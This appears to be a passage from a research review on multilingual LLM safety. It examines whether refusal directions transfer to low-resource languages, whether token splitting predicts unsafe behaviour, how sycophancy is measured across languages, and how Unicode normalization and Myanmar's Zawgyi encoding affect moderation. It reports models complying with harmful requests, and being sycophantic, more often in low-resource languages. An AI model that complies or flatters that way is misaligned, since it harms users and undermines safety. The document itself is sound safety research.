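Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, compared Amharic with three African languages that use the Latin alphabet. Native speakers corrected machine translations of harmful prompts, and also wrote versions adapted to local culture. For each language, the researchers subtracted the average activation for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones. They then calculated how much of the English refusal direction the result retained:

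share retained = (v_English · v_other) ÷ (v_English · v_English) × 100%

In the two-number example, the weak representation differs from a harmless request by (1, 1) and retains 28% of the English direction. The representation in another direction differs by (−3, 4) and retains 0%. A negative share means harmful prompts move the activation in the opposite direction from harmful English prompts. The table gives the results for the corrected translations at layer 16.

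| Language | Script | Mistral | Llama | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | Ethiopic | 2.1% | −7.4% | −1.2% |
| Hausa | Latin | −0.6% | −1.6% | 1.0% |
| Swahili | Latin | −7.4% | 27.3% | −1.1% |
| Twi | Latin | 3.7% | 5.8% | 8.6% |

Almost nothing of the English direction remains in any of the languages, except Swahili in Llama. Amharic has the lowest value in Llama and Qwen2.5, but it is only slightly below Hausa, and in Mistral it scores higher than both Hausa and Swahili, so this kind of failure doesn't require a rare script.

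These figures seem to contradict Aziz and colleagues, who could separate harmful from harmless requests in Amharic and Swahili with a direction derived from other languages. The studies used different prompts. Oppong and colleagues also compared all the models at one layer, while Aziz and colleagues chose the most effective layer for each model. A small average shift can also give a high AUROC if the scores vary little within each group.

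Oppong and colleagues argue that the models encode the harmful concepts but do not connect them to refusal. Their evidence is that the translated and culturally adapted prompts gave nearly identical directions within each language, with cosine similarities from 0.95 to 0.996. But both calculations subtract the same harmless average, so the directions would be similar even if the model had encoded only the general topic. Mistral's answer to one harmful Swahili request is more persuasive evidence. It was in coherent, grammatical Swahili, so the model must have encoded the request's meaning.

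The models' comprehension of Amharic is much more doubtful. Native speakers reported corrupted characters and repeated prompts in the models' Amharic answers, and the corruption was worst in Qwen2.5. Oppong and colleagues say heavy splitting probably distorts the Amharic activations before any refusal could occur. They list this as a possible confounder but did not test it.

*Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages* (Faruna, 2026) uses a simpler measure, the distance between the average activations for harmful requests in English and in another language. On a scale where 0 means the same direction and 1 means perpendicular, Llama 3 8B had distances of 0.41 for Igbo, 0.90 for Arabic and 0.95 for both Swahili and Yoruba. Yet the model refused 90% of the harmful requests in Arabic and only 30% of those in Igbo. The measure does not subtract the average activations for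 harmless requests, so it includes every difference between the two languages, most of which have nothing to do with harm.

Arabic was also unusual when Faruna added the English refusal direction to Llama 3.1 70B's activations. The model then refused nearly all harmful requests in the Nigerian languages Yoruba, Igbo, Hausa and Igala, but refused fewer in Arabic than it had without the addition. Arabic has far more training text than the other four, so a mismatch with the English direction may have a cause other than scarce data.

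### Which studies vary the splitting?

None of the probe studies above isolates the effect of token splitting. Wang and colleagues, Ivanova, Aziz and colleagues, Balani and Panda, Oppong and colleagues and Faruna all vary the language, as does *Decided Upstream, Written Late*. Changing the language also changes the amount of training text, the quality of the translation and the number of tokens. Ifebi and colleagues also rewrote some requests in a different script, which changes the tokens, but their probe results cover only ordinary translations.

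Much of the evidence here also comes from low-resource languages in the Latin alphabet. These are a poor test of heavy splitting, because Mehta and colleagues found that script predicts it better than resource level does. The models are mostly from 2024, and outside researchers cannot read the activations of closed models.

Two other studies vary the splitting while keeping the text the same. *Adversarial Tokenization* (2025) found that models tend to refuse most reliably when text has its standard tokens, which suggests that refusal training depends partly on the split. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) found that the effect of an unusual split on a model's performance differs between languages. Neither result settles what happens in Amharic or Khmer, because an unusual split is unfamiliar to the model, whereas the many short tokens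 of an Amharic word are the only form in which the model was trained on that word.

Researchers could test this directly by training two models on the same text with different tokenizers, one of which splits Amharic heavily, and comparing the models' harmfulness scores on the same Amharic requests. They would have to choose carefully which token to take the activations from, because Zhao and colleagues found the harm signal at the last token of the request, and in a heavily split script that token may be only the final byte of a letter.

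## Does token count predict unsafe behaviour beyond the amount of training data?

Token count predicts several measures related to safety, but the evidence that it does so independently of training data is weak. Three studies from 2026 tested the link. One did not control for training data, and another covered too few languages to separate the two factors. The third covered more languages and found that token count still predicted one of its two measures. None of the three related token counts to refusal rates.

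### Confounding and partial correlation

Heavy splitting and weak training can be correlated without either affecting the other, because scarcity of text contributes to both. Statisticians call this confounding.

One remedy is to compare languages with equal amounts of training text. If the languages whose text is split into more tokens still fail more often, splitting itself may matter. Partial correlation does this numerically by correlating two variables after subtracting from each the part that a third variable, the control, predicts.

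Take six invented languages, three with plenty of training text and three with little. The last two columns show two possible sets of results.

| Language | Training text | Tokens per word | Compliance, case 1 | Compliance, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Plenty | 1 | 5% | 5% |
| B | Plenty | 2 | 8% | 5% |
| C | Plenty | 3 | 5% | 8% |
| D | Little | 7 | 15% | 15% |
| E | Little | 8 | 18% | 15% |
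| F | Little | 9 | 15% | 18% |

Before controlling for training text, the correlation between tokens per word and compliance is 0.93 in case 1 and 0.99 in case 2, which looks like strong evidence in both cases that the tokenizer contributes to unsafe behaviour. To control for training text, we group the languages by how much text they have and subtract each group's average. Languages with plenty of text average 2 tokens per word and 6% compliance, and those with little average 8 tokens and 16%. After subtraction, the token counts in both groups are −1, 0 and +1. The compliance rates in both groups are −1, +2 and −1 percentage points in case 1, and −1, −1 and +2 in case 2.

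In case 1, multiplying each pair and adding the results gives 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 for each group. The partial correlation is therefore zero, and scarcity of text explains the whole relationship. In case 2, the sum is 1 + 0 + 2 = 3 and the partial correlation is 0.87, so more heavily split languages do worse even when the amount of text is the same.

The same result follows from the three ordinary correlations between token count (T), unsafe behaviour (U) and scarcity of text (S):

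partial correlation = (r_TU − r_TS × r_US) ÷ √((1 − r_TS²) × (1 − r_US²))

In case 1, r_TS is 0.965 and r_US is 0.962. Their product is 0.93, which equals r_TU, so the numerator is zero.

### A correlation without a control

Shah and colleagues have by far the largest dataset. They wrote 150 prompts on each of 33 topics, from diet to illegal activities, and tested six models on them in 38 languages, for a total of 1.1 million items. In each prompt, a user states an opinion and invites agreement. They supplied two fixed replies, one that agrees and one that disagrees or declines, and counted the model as sycophantic if it gave the agreeing reply the higher average log-probability per token. The table shows how often this happened. They call five languages "zero-shot" because they are almost absent from instruction training: Assamese, Burmese, Khmer, Lao and Odia.

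| Model | High-resource | Low-resource | Zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1% | 31.5% | 35.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26.3% | 42.5% | 45.2% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3% | 46.6% | 55.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 52.8% | 57.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0% | 26.9% | 39.2% |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5% | 19.5% | 56.8% |

They then correlated sycophancy with tokens per word. The correlation was strong in general-purpose models such as Mistral and Qwen but did not hold in Gemma 3 and Sarvam-M. They call their findings causal evidence that safety depends on vocabulary coverage. But they did not control for resource level, so the correlation could come from a situation like either case 1 or case 2.

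A separate regression included resource tier but not token counts. Tier alone explained between 32% and 72% of the variation between languages, depending on the model. Adding language family and script raised this to between 61% and about 90%, which Shah and colleagues take as confirmation that the structure of a language matters. However, 13 of the 18 scripts in the study each appear in only one language. If each script has its own term, as the published equation implies, the term for Khmer script, for example, fits whatever rate the Khmer prompts produced.

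Family and script together would then add 23 independent terms to a regression on 38 languages. On average, 23 random terms would explain about two thirds of the variation that tier leaves unexplained. Family and script explained between 42% and 67% of it, which is no more than chance would produce.

### What the sycophancy score measures

Shah and colleagues count tokens per space-delimited word, which inflates the figures for Khmer, Lao and Burmese. All three are in the zero-shot tier, where sycophancy is highest, so this could strengthen the correlation. But it also inflates the figures for Thai, Chinese and Japanese, which they class as high-resource, and that would weaken it. The net effect is unclear. Using rank correlation also reduces the distortion, because Khmer would probably rank near the top on any measure of splitting.

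Scoring replies is a second difficulty. A per-token average depends on how many tokens the reply contains, as in the Amharic example earlier. In the following invented case, the reply that declines is more probable under both tokenizers because its total loss is lower.

| | Declining reply | Agreeing reply |
|---|---|---|
| Total loss | 12 bits | 15 bits |
| Tokens with light splitting | 6 | 6 |
| Loss per token | 2.0 | 2.5 |
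| Tokens with heavy splitting | 20 | 30 |
| Loss per token | 0.6 | 0.5 |

With light splitting, the declining reply has the lower loss per token, so the study's method would record a safe preference. Heavy splitting gives the agreeing reply the lower loss per token, so the method would count the same preference as sycophancy. This reversal happens only if splitting lengthens one reply more than the other, for instance because it contains more rare words. The bias could also favour the declining reply. Rescoring the replies by total loss or by loss per character would show how much the bias matters.

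A model that chose between the replies at random would agree half the time. In the zero-shot tier, three of the six models are below 50%, and the other three exceed it by at most 7.2 percentage points. Much of the increase may therefore come from models losing the ability to tell the replies apart.

The results by topic fit this reading. In Qwen, the gap between high-resource and zero-shot languages was 18.2 points on neutral topics and 19.8 on safety-critical ones, so the problem was not specific to dangerous requests. Chance cannot explain all the results, though, because several models agreed more than 70% of the time on safety-critical topics in languages such as Khmer and Lao.

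Sycophancy can also vary while the script stays the same. *Extending Beacon to Hindi* (Sattigeri, 2026) compared English prompts with literal Hindi translations and culturally adapted Hindi versions in four open models, and concluded that cultural adaptation drives the difference in sycophancy between English and Hindi. Both Hindi versions use Devanagari, so script cannot explain a difference between them, though the experiment had only 50 prompts per version.

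### Sarvam-M uses Mistral's tokenizer

The causal claim rests mainly on Gemma 3 and Sarvam-M, a model for Indian languages from the Indian developer Sarvam AI. Both are about as sycophantic in low-resource languages, most of them Indian, as in high-resource ones. Shah and colleagues attribute this to the models' tokenizers, which were built to handle Indian scripts efficiently. Both models are more sycophantic in Khmer and Lao, where their token counts are high.

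*BrahmicTokenizer-131K* confirms that Sarvam-M's tokenizer has the same merges as Mistral's Tekken, so any explanation of the model's behaviour that relies on added Indian-language tokens is mistaken. Sarvam AI's technical post, *Sarvam-M*, describes how the company fine-tuned the model from Mistral Small, which has 24 billion parameters. The developers tried adding Indian-language tokens to the vocabulary, but the model lost knowledge that extensive fine-tuning did not restore, and they list the attempt among their failed experiments.

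Tekken still splits most Indian languages fairly lightly. Across the nine Indian languages that appear in both the low-resource tier and the *BrahmicTokenizer-131K* comparison, the average is 2.5 tokens per word for Gemma 3, 3.4 for Sarvam-M and 9.9 for Llama 3.1. Google DeepMind's *Sarvam AI built a translation model with Gemma 3* also ranks Gemma ahead of Mistral Small, and gives this as Sarvam's reason for choosing Gemma for a later translation model. Low token counts may therefore have helped both Gemma 3 and Sarvam-M in the sycophancy test. They do not explain why Sarvam-M was the less sycophantic of the two in the low-resource tier, since its tokenizer splits these languages more.

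Sarvam-M and Mistral Small use the same tokenizer and differ only in their training. About a third of Sarvam-M's fine-tuning samples were in Indian languages. Of those samples, 28% were in Hindi and 8% were in each of nine other languages, including Odia. The table shows the quality of both models' chat answers, which Sarvam AI scored from 0 to 9 with its own scoring model.

| Language | Tokens per word, both models | Mistral Small | Sarvam-M |
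|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 1.94 | 8.10 | 8.30 |
| Tamil | 3.59 | 7.40 | 7.92 |
| Malayalam | 4.74 | 7.50 | 8.19 |
| Odia | 18.18 | 3.43 | 7.82 |

Before the extra training, Odia's score was 4.67 points below Hindi's, and afterwards the difference was 0.48. Further training can bring a language that is split into very many tokens close to the others, at least in chat quality. Refusals and resistance to sycophancy may not improve in the same way. Shah and colleagues' table can't be used to check this, because they tested the older Mistral 7B, which differs from Sarvam-M in size and tokenizer as well as in training.

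Shah and colleagues' zero-shot tier includes Odia and Assamese, which could help separate the effect of token count from that of training data. Sarvam AI fine-tuned Sarvam-M on Odia but does not list Assamese among its training languages, while the tokenizer needs 18.18 tokens per word for Odia and only 4.72 for Assamese. The model should therefore be more sycophantic in Odia if splitting drives sycophancy, but more sycophantic in Assamese if a lack of training data does. The tier's average of 56.8% combines the two languages, but Shah and colleagues have released their data and code, so others could compare them.

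### Nine languages are too few

Balani and Panda controlled for resource level. They measured how far AUROC fell when they replaced unrelated harmless requests with harmless ones that look harmful. They divided the number of tokens in each translation by the number of words in the English original, so the measure also works for languages written without spaces. The table shows how strongly token count and resource tier each correlated with the fall in AUROC.

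| Predictor | Controls | Qwen2.5 7B | Aya Expanse 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token count | None | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| Token count | Translation quality, resource tier | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| Resource tier | Translation quality | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Resource tier | Translation quality, token count | 0.28 | 0.42 |

These estimates are far too uncertain to support the tokenizer explanation, though at face value they favour it. On Qwen, the correlation for token count barely changes when the controls are added, while the one for resource tier falls by more than half. With nine languages and two controls, a partial correlation must exceed about 0.75 to be significant at the 5% level, and none in the second and fourth rows does. A study would need about 26 languages to have an 80% chance of detecting a true partial correlation of 0.55.

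The published p-values also make the evidence look slightly stronger than it is, because they were calculated without adjusting for the number of controls. For token count with both controls, the p-values should be about 0.19 on Qwen and 0.20 on Aya, instead of 0.118 and 0.128. For resource tier on Qwen, controlling only for translation quality, the p-value should be about 0.056 instead of 0.038, which puts it just above the significance threshold.

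Single languages strongly affect the results in a sample this small. When Balani and Panda removed Amharic, the correlation between translation quality and the fall in AUROC on Qwen weakened from −0.75 to −0.46. Hindi is the clearest exception to the tokenizer explanation. On Qwen, Hindi needs 5.34 tokens per English word and Amharic 5.16, yet AUROC fell by 0.069 in Hindi and 0.416 in Amharic. Hindi has much more training text than Amharic, so we would expect this difference if the amount of data were the main cause.

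Balani and Panda treat Hindi as an exception on both models, but this is less convincing for Aya. Its tokenizer uses 3.93 tokens per English word for Hindi and 8.06 for Amharic, so either token count or the amount of training data could explain why AUROC fell less in Hindi. Telugu is also hard to explain by token count, because it has the highest count on both models but its AUROC fell only about half as much as Amharic's.

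Resource tier is also a crude control. It has three levels, and the languages with by far the largest falls in AUROC (Telugu, Swahili and Amharic) all share the lowest one. It therefore does not control for any differences in training text among those three.

### The assistant persona in 31 languages

Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) studied a larger sample of 31 languages in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*. In each language, they measured the direction in Qwen3-32B's activations that separates its normal behaviour as an assistant from playing a character, such as a soldier or a genie. They asked the model the same 50 questions with and without instructions to play one of 30 roles. They then averaged the activations over each answer and subtracted the role-playing average from the normal one.

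The direction is related to safety but differs from the refusal direction. Yoo and colleagues gave the model harmful requests in nine languages, along with an instruction to play an amoral character. The model gave clear, useful help with 51% of the requests. Pushing its activations towards the assistant end reduced this to 23%, and pushing them the other way raised it to 58%.

For each language, they measured the direction's length, which shows how far apart the two kinds of behaviour are, and its cosine similarity to the English direction. They compared both measurements with tokens per character and with the language's share of pages in Common Crawl, a large public collection of web text. The first two rows below are rank correlations. The last two are coefficients from regressions that include both predictors, so each shows the association with one predictor when the other is held constant.

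| Predictor | Length of direction | Similarity to English |
|---|---|---|
| Web share alone | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| Token count alone | −0.76 | −0.88 |
| Web share, controlling for token count | 0.76 (p < 0.001) | 0.49 (p = 0.002) |
| Token count, controlling for web share | Not significant (p = 0.544) | −0.43 (p = 0.005) |

Web share remains a strong predictor of unsafe behaviour, and token count adds no detectable predictive power beyond it. Scarcity of text must therefore act at least partly through something other than splitting.

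Token count, however, remains significantly associated with similarity to English. The association is almost as large as that of web share, and token count alone is a better predictor than web share alone. This is the best evidence in the three studies that token count carries information beyond a measure of training data.

The association may still come from the measurement. Yoo and colleagues averaged activations over all the tokens in an answer, so an answer in a heavily split language contributes many fragments that hold little meaning. They point out that this alone could lower the similarity to English. The persona directions for two languages could therefore appear different even if the model behaves identically in both.

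Chinese could also account for part of it. Yoo and colleagues counted tokens per character, which makes Chinese look more heavily split than it is. The Chinese persona direction also has a similarity of only 0.62 to the English one, the lowest of any high-resource language. They suggest this may reflect training to follow rules on politically sensitive topics, which is unrelated to tokens.

They repeated the analysis with tokens per word in the 26 languages where that measure works, which leaves out Chinese, Japanese, Thai and Burmese. The coefficient for web share and similarity rose from 0.49 to 0.65. They do not give the coefficient for token count in these 26 languages, so it is unclear how much of its association remains.

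As in the refusal studies, the language that does worst, Swahili, uses Latin script. It has the lowest similarity to English, at 0.38, and Spanish has the highest, at 0.91. Random variation is unlikely to explain the Swahili figure, because two independent runs in Swahili produced directions with a similarity of 0.89 to each other. The relationships with web share also appeared in Gemma 2 27B and, more weakly, in Llama 3.3 70B, but the analysis that controls for token count covers only Qwen3-32B.

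### Web share is a weak proxy for training data

Developers rarely publish how much text in each language they used, so researchers substitute public figures such as web share, which can be badly wrong for a particular model. In Qwen, Chinese has the longest persona direction of the 31 languages, longer than English's. Yoo and colleagues note that Alibaba, the Chinese company that develops Qwen, probably used more Chinese text than the web share suggests.

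Public figures on training data are even less informative about post-training. Sarvam AI gave Bengali and Odia equal shares of the fine-tuning data for Sarvam-M, although far more text exists in Bengali. A study that estimated the model's Odia training from Odia's share of web text would miss most of the training that changed the model.

An imperfect control for the amount of training text can make splitting appear to affect unsafe behaviour when it does not. Suppose scarcity of training text has a correlation of 0.80 with token count and 0.75 with unsafe behaviour, and splitting itself has no effect. Token count and unsafe behaviour will then have a correlation of 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60. Controlling for the true amount of text reduces this correlation to zero, but controlling for an inaccurate estimate can leave some of it.

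Now suppose researchers have only a proxy that has a correlation of 0.80 with the true amount of text and is otherwise random. Its correlations with token count and unsafe behaviour will be 0.64 and 0.60. The formula gives:

(0.60 − 0.64 × 0.60) ÷ √((1 − 0.64²) × (1 − 0.60²)) = 0.35

Token count has no independent effect, but it appears to have a moderate one because it still correlates with aspects of the training text that the proxy does not measure.

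This worry is realistic because developers often build the tokenizer from a sample of the model's training data. If a developer collected unusually large amounts of Armenian text, for example, the tokenizer would probably split Armenian less and the model would know it better, but Armenian's share of web text would stay the same. Token count could then be a better guide to the hidden training data than web share is.

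Tokens per character and tokens per word are imperfect measures of splitting, so controlling for training data may make its effect look smaller than it is. A null result from these studies would therefore not rule out a real effect.

### The experiment that would settle it

The most direct test is to train models on identical text with different tokenizers, give them identical safety training, and compare how often they refuse harmful requests. The experiments with Meister's models and the Nepali models described earlier came close to the first step, but they did not test refusal.

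The tokenizers should differ as little as possible outside the script being tested. *BrahmicTokenizer-131K* and Tekken only partly meet this condition. Both have 131,072 tokens, and they need similar numbers of tokens per English word (1.24 and 1.27) but very different numbers per Odia word (4.13 and 18.18). However, they also differ in many other scripts, because *BrahmicTokenizer-131K* made room for new tokens by removing those for Chinese, Arabic, Cyrillic and six other groups of scripts.

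A cleaner design would train two models, one using a tokenizer with Odia tokens and the other using a copy with those tokens removed. The copy would split Odia into many more tokens but leave English unchanged. Both models could then learn to refuse from identically tokenized English examples, and any difference in Odia refusals would come from how the tokenizer splits Odia.

The researchers should also vary the amount of Odia text, which requires four models:

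| | Plenty of Odia text | Little Odia text |
|---|---|---|
| Odia tokens kept | Model 1 | Model 2 |
| Odia tokens removed | Model 3 | Model 4 |

If splitting weakens refusal by itself, model 3 should refuse less often than model 1, and model 4 less often than model 2. If only scarcity matters, removing the tokens should make no difference in either column. If splitting does harm only when text is scarce, model 4 should refuse less often than model 2, while models 1 and 3 should refuse about equally often. The Sarvam-M results make this last outcome plausible, since Odia had a very low chat score only before the extra training.

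"Identical training" can mean the same text or the same number of tokens. With equal text, the models without Odia tokens use more computation because they process several times as many tokens for each Odia sentence. With equal token counts, they see less Odia text, which again confounds token count with the amount of training data. Equal text is the better main comparison, and a second run with equal computation would show how much splitting hurts a model when the developer's budget is fixed.

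Scale is the main practical obstacle. The models must understand Odia well enough to give harmful help, or most of their failures to refuse will be irrelevant answers. Meister's models were too small even for a reading comprehension test, so a test of refusal would probably need larger ones. Researchers would have to train each one several times with different random starting points, because a difference between single runs could be due to chance. Odia speakers should then sort the answers into refusals, harmful help and neither, and check whether the models also refuse harmless requests.

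Changing the tokenizer of a finished model would take less compute, but the results would be harder to interpret. When Sarvam AI added Indian-language tokens to Mistral Small, the model lost general knowledge. If a model with new tokens refused less often, it would again be unclear whether the cause was the lower token count or this kind of damage.

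## What if the same script can be encoded in more than one way?

Text that looks the same to readers can reach a language model as different tokens if it is encoded differently. Normalization can remove some of these differences by converting equivalent encodings to one standard form. It does not help with Zawgyi, an encoding that conflicts with Unicode and that most phones in Myanmar used until about 2019. There appear to be no published tests of whether models refuse harmful requests less reliably in one encoding than in another.

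### Characters with two official encodings

Korean writers group letters into syllable blocks. Unicode has a code point for each modern block and others for the separate letters, so the syllable 한 (*han*) has two encodings.

| Encoding of 한 | Code points | Bytes |
|---|---|---|
| One syllable | U+D55C | ED 95 9C |
| Three letters (*h*, *a*, *n*) | U+1112, U+1161, U+11AB | E1 84 92, E1 85 A1, E1 86 AB |

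A tokenizer with a token for a whole Korean syllable can use it only when the syllable is encoded as a single character. The same syllable encoded as separate letters may take as many as nine tokens. Korean keyboards normally produce whole syllables, but separate letters can enter ordinary text when someone pastes a file name from a Mac. The macOS file manager still breaks up characters in file names, according to the Unicode Consortium's *Normalization*.

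Hindi writers put a dot below some consonants to mark borrowed sounds. The letter क़ (*qa*) can be encoded as the single character U+0958, which takes three bytes, or as the plain letter क followed by a separate dot, which takes six. In Unicode, such pairs are canonically equivalent, meaning they represent the same character and should look and behave alike.

The pre-tokenizer can widen the difference, because the rules that split words at vowel signs also split them at the separate dot. The table shows the fewest tokens that each of three pre-tokenizers allows for क़लम (*qalam*, "pen").

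| Pre-tokenizer | क़ as one character | क़ as letter and dot |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 1 | 3 |
| Llama 3 | 1 | 2 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 1 |

Accented Latin letters have the same problem. *Boundless Byte Pair Encoding* (2025) points out that common pre-tokenizers cut é into two chunks if the accent is a separate character.

### What normalization repairs and what it loses

The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) defines four forms, three of which matter here:

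- NFD splits each character into its canonical parts and sorts any combining marks into a fixed order.
- NFC does the same, then recombines the parts into single characters where the standard allows it.
- NFKC also replaces characters that the standard treats as variants of others, such as superscripts and ligatures, before it recombines the parts.

| Input | NFD | NFC | NFKC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 한, either encoding | Three letters | One syllable | One syllable |
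| क़, either encoding | Letter and dot | Letter and dot | Letter and dot |
| Yoruba ọ́, marks typed in either order | o, dot, accent | ọ, accent | ọ, accent |
| Thai vowel ำ (*am*) | Unchanged | Unchanged | Two characters |
| 2⁵ | Unchanged | Unchanged | 25 |

NFC usually gives the shorter encoding, but क़ is one of a small set of exceptions in Indian scripts, Tibetan and Hebrew. NFC always replaces its three-byte form with the six-byte pair, so a tokenizer that applies NFC and then Llama 3's rule for words needs at least two tokens for *qalam*, however the writer typed it.

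Unicode has no single character for an *o* with both a dot below and an acute accent, so this Yoruba vowel keeps a separate accent even after NFC. Pre-tokenizers that accept only letters therefore cut Yoruba words at such vowels. Fully marked Yoruba is an exception to the claim in *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters* that ordinary text in the Latin alphabet has no combining marks after NFC.

NFC preserves how text looks, but software cannot recover the original code points from the result. *Boundless Byte Pair Encoding* mentions this as an argument against normalizing at all. NFKC can also change the meaning of text, for example by turning 2⁵ into 25. The Unicode Consortium warns against applying NFKC blindly to arbitrary text and recommends NFC for general use.

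### Which tokenizers normalize their input

According to *MoTo* (2026), the tokenizers of GPT-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 apply no normalization, while those of Qwen3 and Cohere's Aya apply NFC. Qwen3 therefore receives the same tokens for both encodings of 한, while Llama 3 receives different tokens for each.

Published token counts mostly leave out this variation. Somide and *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters* both converted their test sentences to NFC before counting. Somide also planned to compare NFC with NFD for Amharic, Tigrinya and languages in Arabic script, and suggested that a mismatch could double the token count. Amharic and Tigrinya should show almost no difference, because Unicode does not split Ethiopic letters into smaller parts. In Arabic script, only a few letters, such as آ, have a canonical decomposition.

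Normalization has only a small measured effect on token counts in typical text. *Multilingual Tokenization through the Lens of Indian Languages* (2025) compared tokenizers trained for 17 languages with and without extra spelling rules for each script. The rules changed up to 6% of the unique words in a language and reduced tokens per word slightly but consistently. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut, 2026) compared models that were identical except for their tokenizers, some of which applied NFC, some NFD and some neither. The choice of tokenizer affected how well the models predicted text in all 31 languages, and mattered most in those with little training text. But the tokenizers also differed in other ways, so the results don't show how much normalization contributed. Normalization could have a larger effect on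 the few words that have two encodings than an average over ordinary text suggests.

### Lookalikes that normalization leaves alone

Some spellings look the same or nearly the same but are not equivalent under Unicode, so none of the normalization forms merges the pairs below.

| Word | One encoding | Another encoding |
|---|---|---|
| Khmer ស្ត្រី ("woman") | *s*, subscript *t*, subscript *r*, vowel | *s*, subscript *r*, subscript *t*, vowel |
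| Malayalam അവൻ (*avan*, "he") | Final *n* as one character (3 bytes) | *n*, vowel-cancelling sign, invisible joiner (9 bytes) |
| Persian کارها (*kārhā*, "works") | Five letters (10 bytes) | The same letters with an invisible non-joiner before the plural ending (13 bytes) |
| Persian ایران (*Irān*) | Persian *y*, U+06CC | Arabic *y*, U+064A |

When a Khmer syllable has two subscripts, they appear in the same places in many fonts whichever the writer types first. Normalization keeps both orders because it sorts only certain combining marks, and a Khmer subscript consists of an invisible sign followed by an ordinary letter, which normalization never moves. Both orders take the same number of bytes, but a tokenizer that has learned a token for the common order can't use it for the other.

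The invisible characters in the Malayalam and Persian rows are the zero-width joiner and the zero-width non-joiner, which control how neighbouring letters connect. Malayalam writers needed the joiner for a final *n* until Unicode added a separate character for that letter in 2008, and older text still contains the longer sequence. Persian writers use the non-joiner to keep a word and its ending visually separate. The non-joiner makes no visible difference after an *r*, which never connects to the next letter.

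Deleting these characters would make some variant spellings identical but damage others. *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters* found that the tokenizers of mT5, a multilingual model from Google, and NLLB-200, a translation model from Meta, remove both joiners. This does little harm to *kārhā*, but in Malayalam, removing the joiner from the older spelling of *avan* ("he") produces *avanu* ("to him").

### Zawgyi gives the same code points other meanings

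Zawgyi is a font for Burmese with its own encoding. It uses the range of code points that Unicode reserves for the Burmese script, but assigns many of them to different signs. *Fixing Burmese* (Carr, Hoffman and Swartz, 2018), a presentation by Google engineers, gives the Burmese name of Myanmar in both encodings. The table shows its first word, မြန်မာ.

| Position | Unicode text | Zawgyi text | Meaning of the Zawgyi code point in Unicode |
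|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | U+1019, letter *m* | U+103B | Sign for *y* after a consonant |
| 2 | U+103C, sign for *r* after a consonant | U+1019 | Letter *m* |
| 3 | U+1014, letter *n* | U+1014 | Letter *n* |
| 4 | U+103A, vowel-cancelling sign | U+1039 | Sign that stacks the next consonant below |
| 5 | U+1019, letter *m* | U+1019 | Letter *m* |
| 6 | U+102C, vowel *ā* | U+102C | Vowel *ā* |

In the Burmese spelling of "Myanmar", Zawgyi stores the *r* sign before the *m* because the sign's stroke begins to the left of the *m*. Unicode stores the consonant first, in the order of pronunciation. Zawgyi also has up to eight code points for this sign, each with a shape that fits different neighbouring characters, whereas Unicode has one and leaves the shape to the font. To make room, Zawgyi uses code points that Unicode assigns to other languages of Myanmar. For the *n* in the same word, it uses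 the code point of a tone mark in Rumai Palaung, a minority language.

None of the normalization forms changes either version of the word in the table. The Zawgyi version is a sequence of valid Unicode characters that makes no sense when read as Unicode, and nothing in the code points marks it as Zawgyi. Software has to detect the encoding and then convert the text.

Google's detector, Myanmar Tools, looks at each pair of neighbouring code points and compares how often the second follows the first in the two encodings:

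score = sum over all pairs of log(probability in Unicode text ÷ probability in Zawgyi text)

A high score indicates Unicode and a low score indicates Zawgyi. In Google's examples, a score of −24.0 means the text is almost certainly Zawgyi, and +10.7 means it is almost certainly Unicode. A word that starts with the *y* sign, as in the table, would count strongly towards Zawgyi.

The Unicode Consortium's *Myanmar* explains that detection cannot be perfect because some strings are valid in both encodings. The syllable *mā* at the end of the table is one of them. Misdetection is harmless when both readings give the same word, but they don't always. Google's search engine tried both versions of the uncertain queries that conversion would change (about 3%). Older detectors with hand-written rules also mistook Shan and Mon text for Zawgyi, so conversion garbled it.

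### How Zawgyi affected moderation in Myanmar

Unicode has included the Burmese script since 1999. Ye Myat Thu, who developed the Zawgyi font, told Frontier Myanmar that when Zawgyi first appeared in 2006, Unicode could not handle the signs for *y*, *r*, *w* and *h* after a consonant. According to Frontier Myanmar's *Zawgyi to Unicode*, activists and citizen journalists spread the font during the 2007 protests, and telephone companies then adopted it.

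By mid-2017, Google could confidently classify 78.7% of its Burmese search queries as Zawgyi and 0.9% as Unicode, with the rest uncertain. A search for the country's name returned about 3 million results in Unicode and 100,000 in Zawgyi, so most people were typing in the encoding that returned fewer results.

The split also made hate speech harder to find and report. In August 2018, during a period of severe ethnic violence, Facebook product manager Su wrote in *Update on Myanmar* (2018) that over 90% of the country's phones used Zawgyi. Their owners could not properly read instructions in Unicode, including those for reporting posts. Su gave font problems as one reason users reported so little harmful content in Burmese.

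Facebook's *Integrating autoconversion* explains that Zawgyi also made it hard to train classifiers for hate speech, because it has many code points for one sign. From about September 2018, the company converted all text to Unicode before its classifiers processed it.

The published figures do not show how much conversion helped. Facebook (2018) reports that, of the hate speech it removed or otherwise acted on in Myanmar, it found 13% without a user report in late 2017, 52% in the second quarter of 2018 and 63% in the third. Most of the rise came before the conversion system, while the company was hiring reviewers and improving its classifiers. The percentages also exclude hate speech that nobody found.

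Facebook's engineers warned that Zawgyi detection is less accurate on short messages. They trained their detector on Facebook posts because people there use more slang, abbreviations and misspellings than on web pages. A chatbot that converted Zawgyi would face the same difficulties, since many prompts are short and informal.

### How much Zawgyi text remains

Myanmar's government and technology industry set 1 October 2019 as the date for the switch to Unicode. Government departments had moved by April, although the information ministry still announced the change to news organizations in an email written in Zawgyi. An IT specialist quoted by Frontier Myanmar expected many people, but not everyone, to switch within three months.

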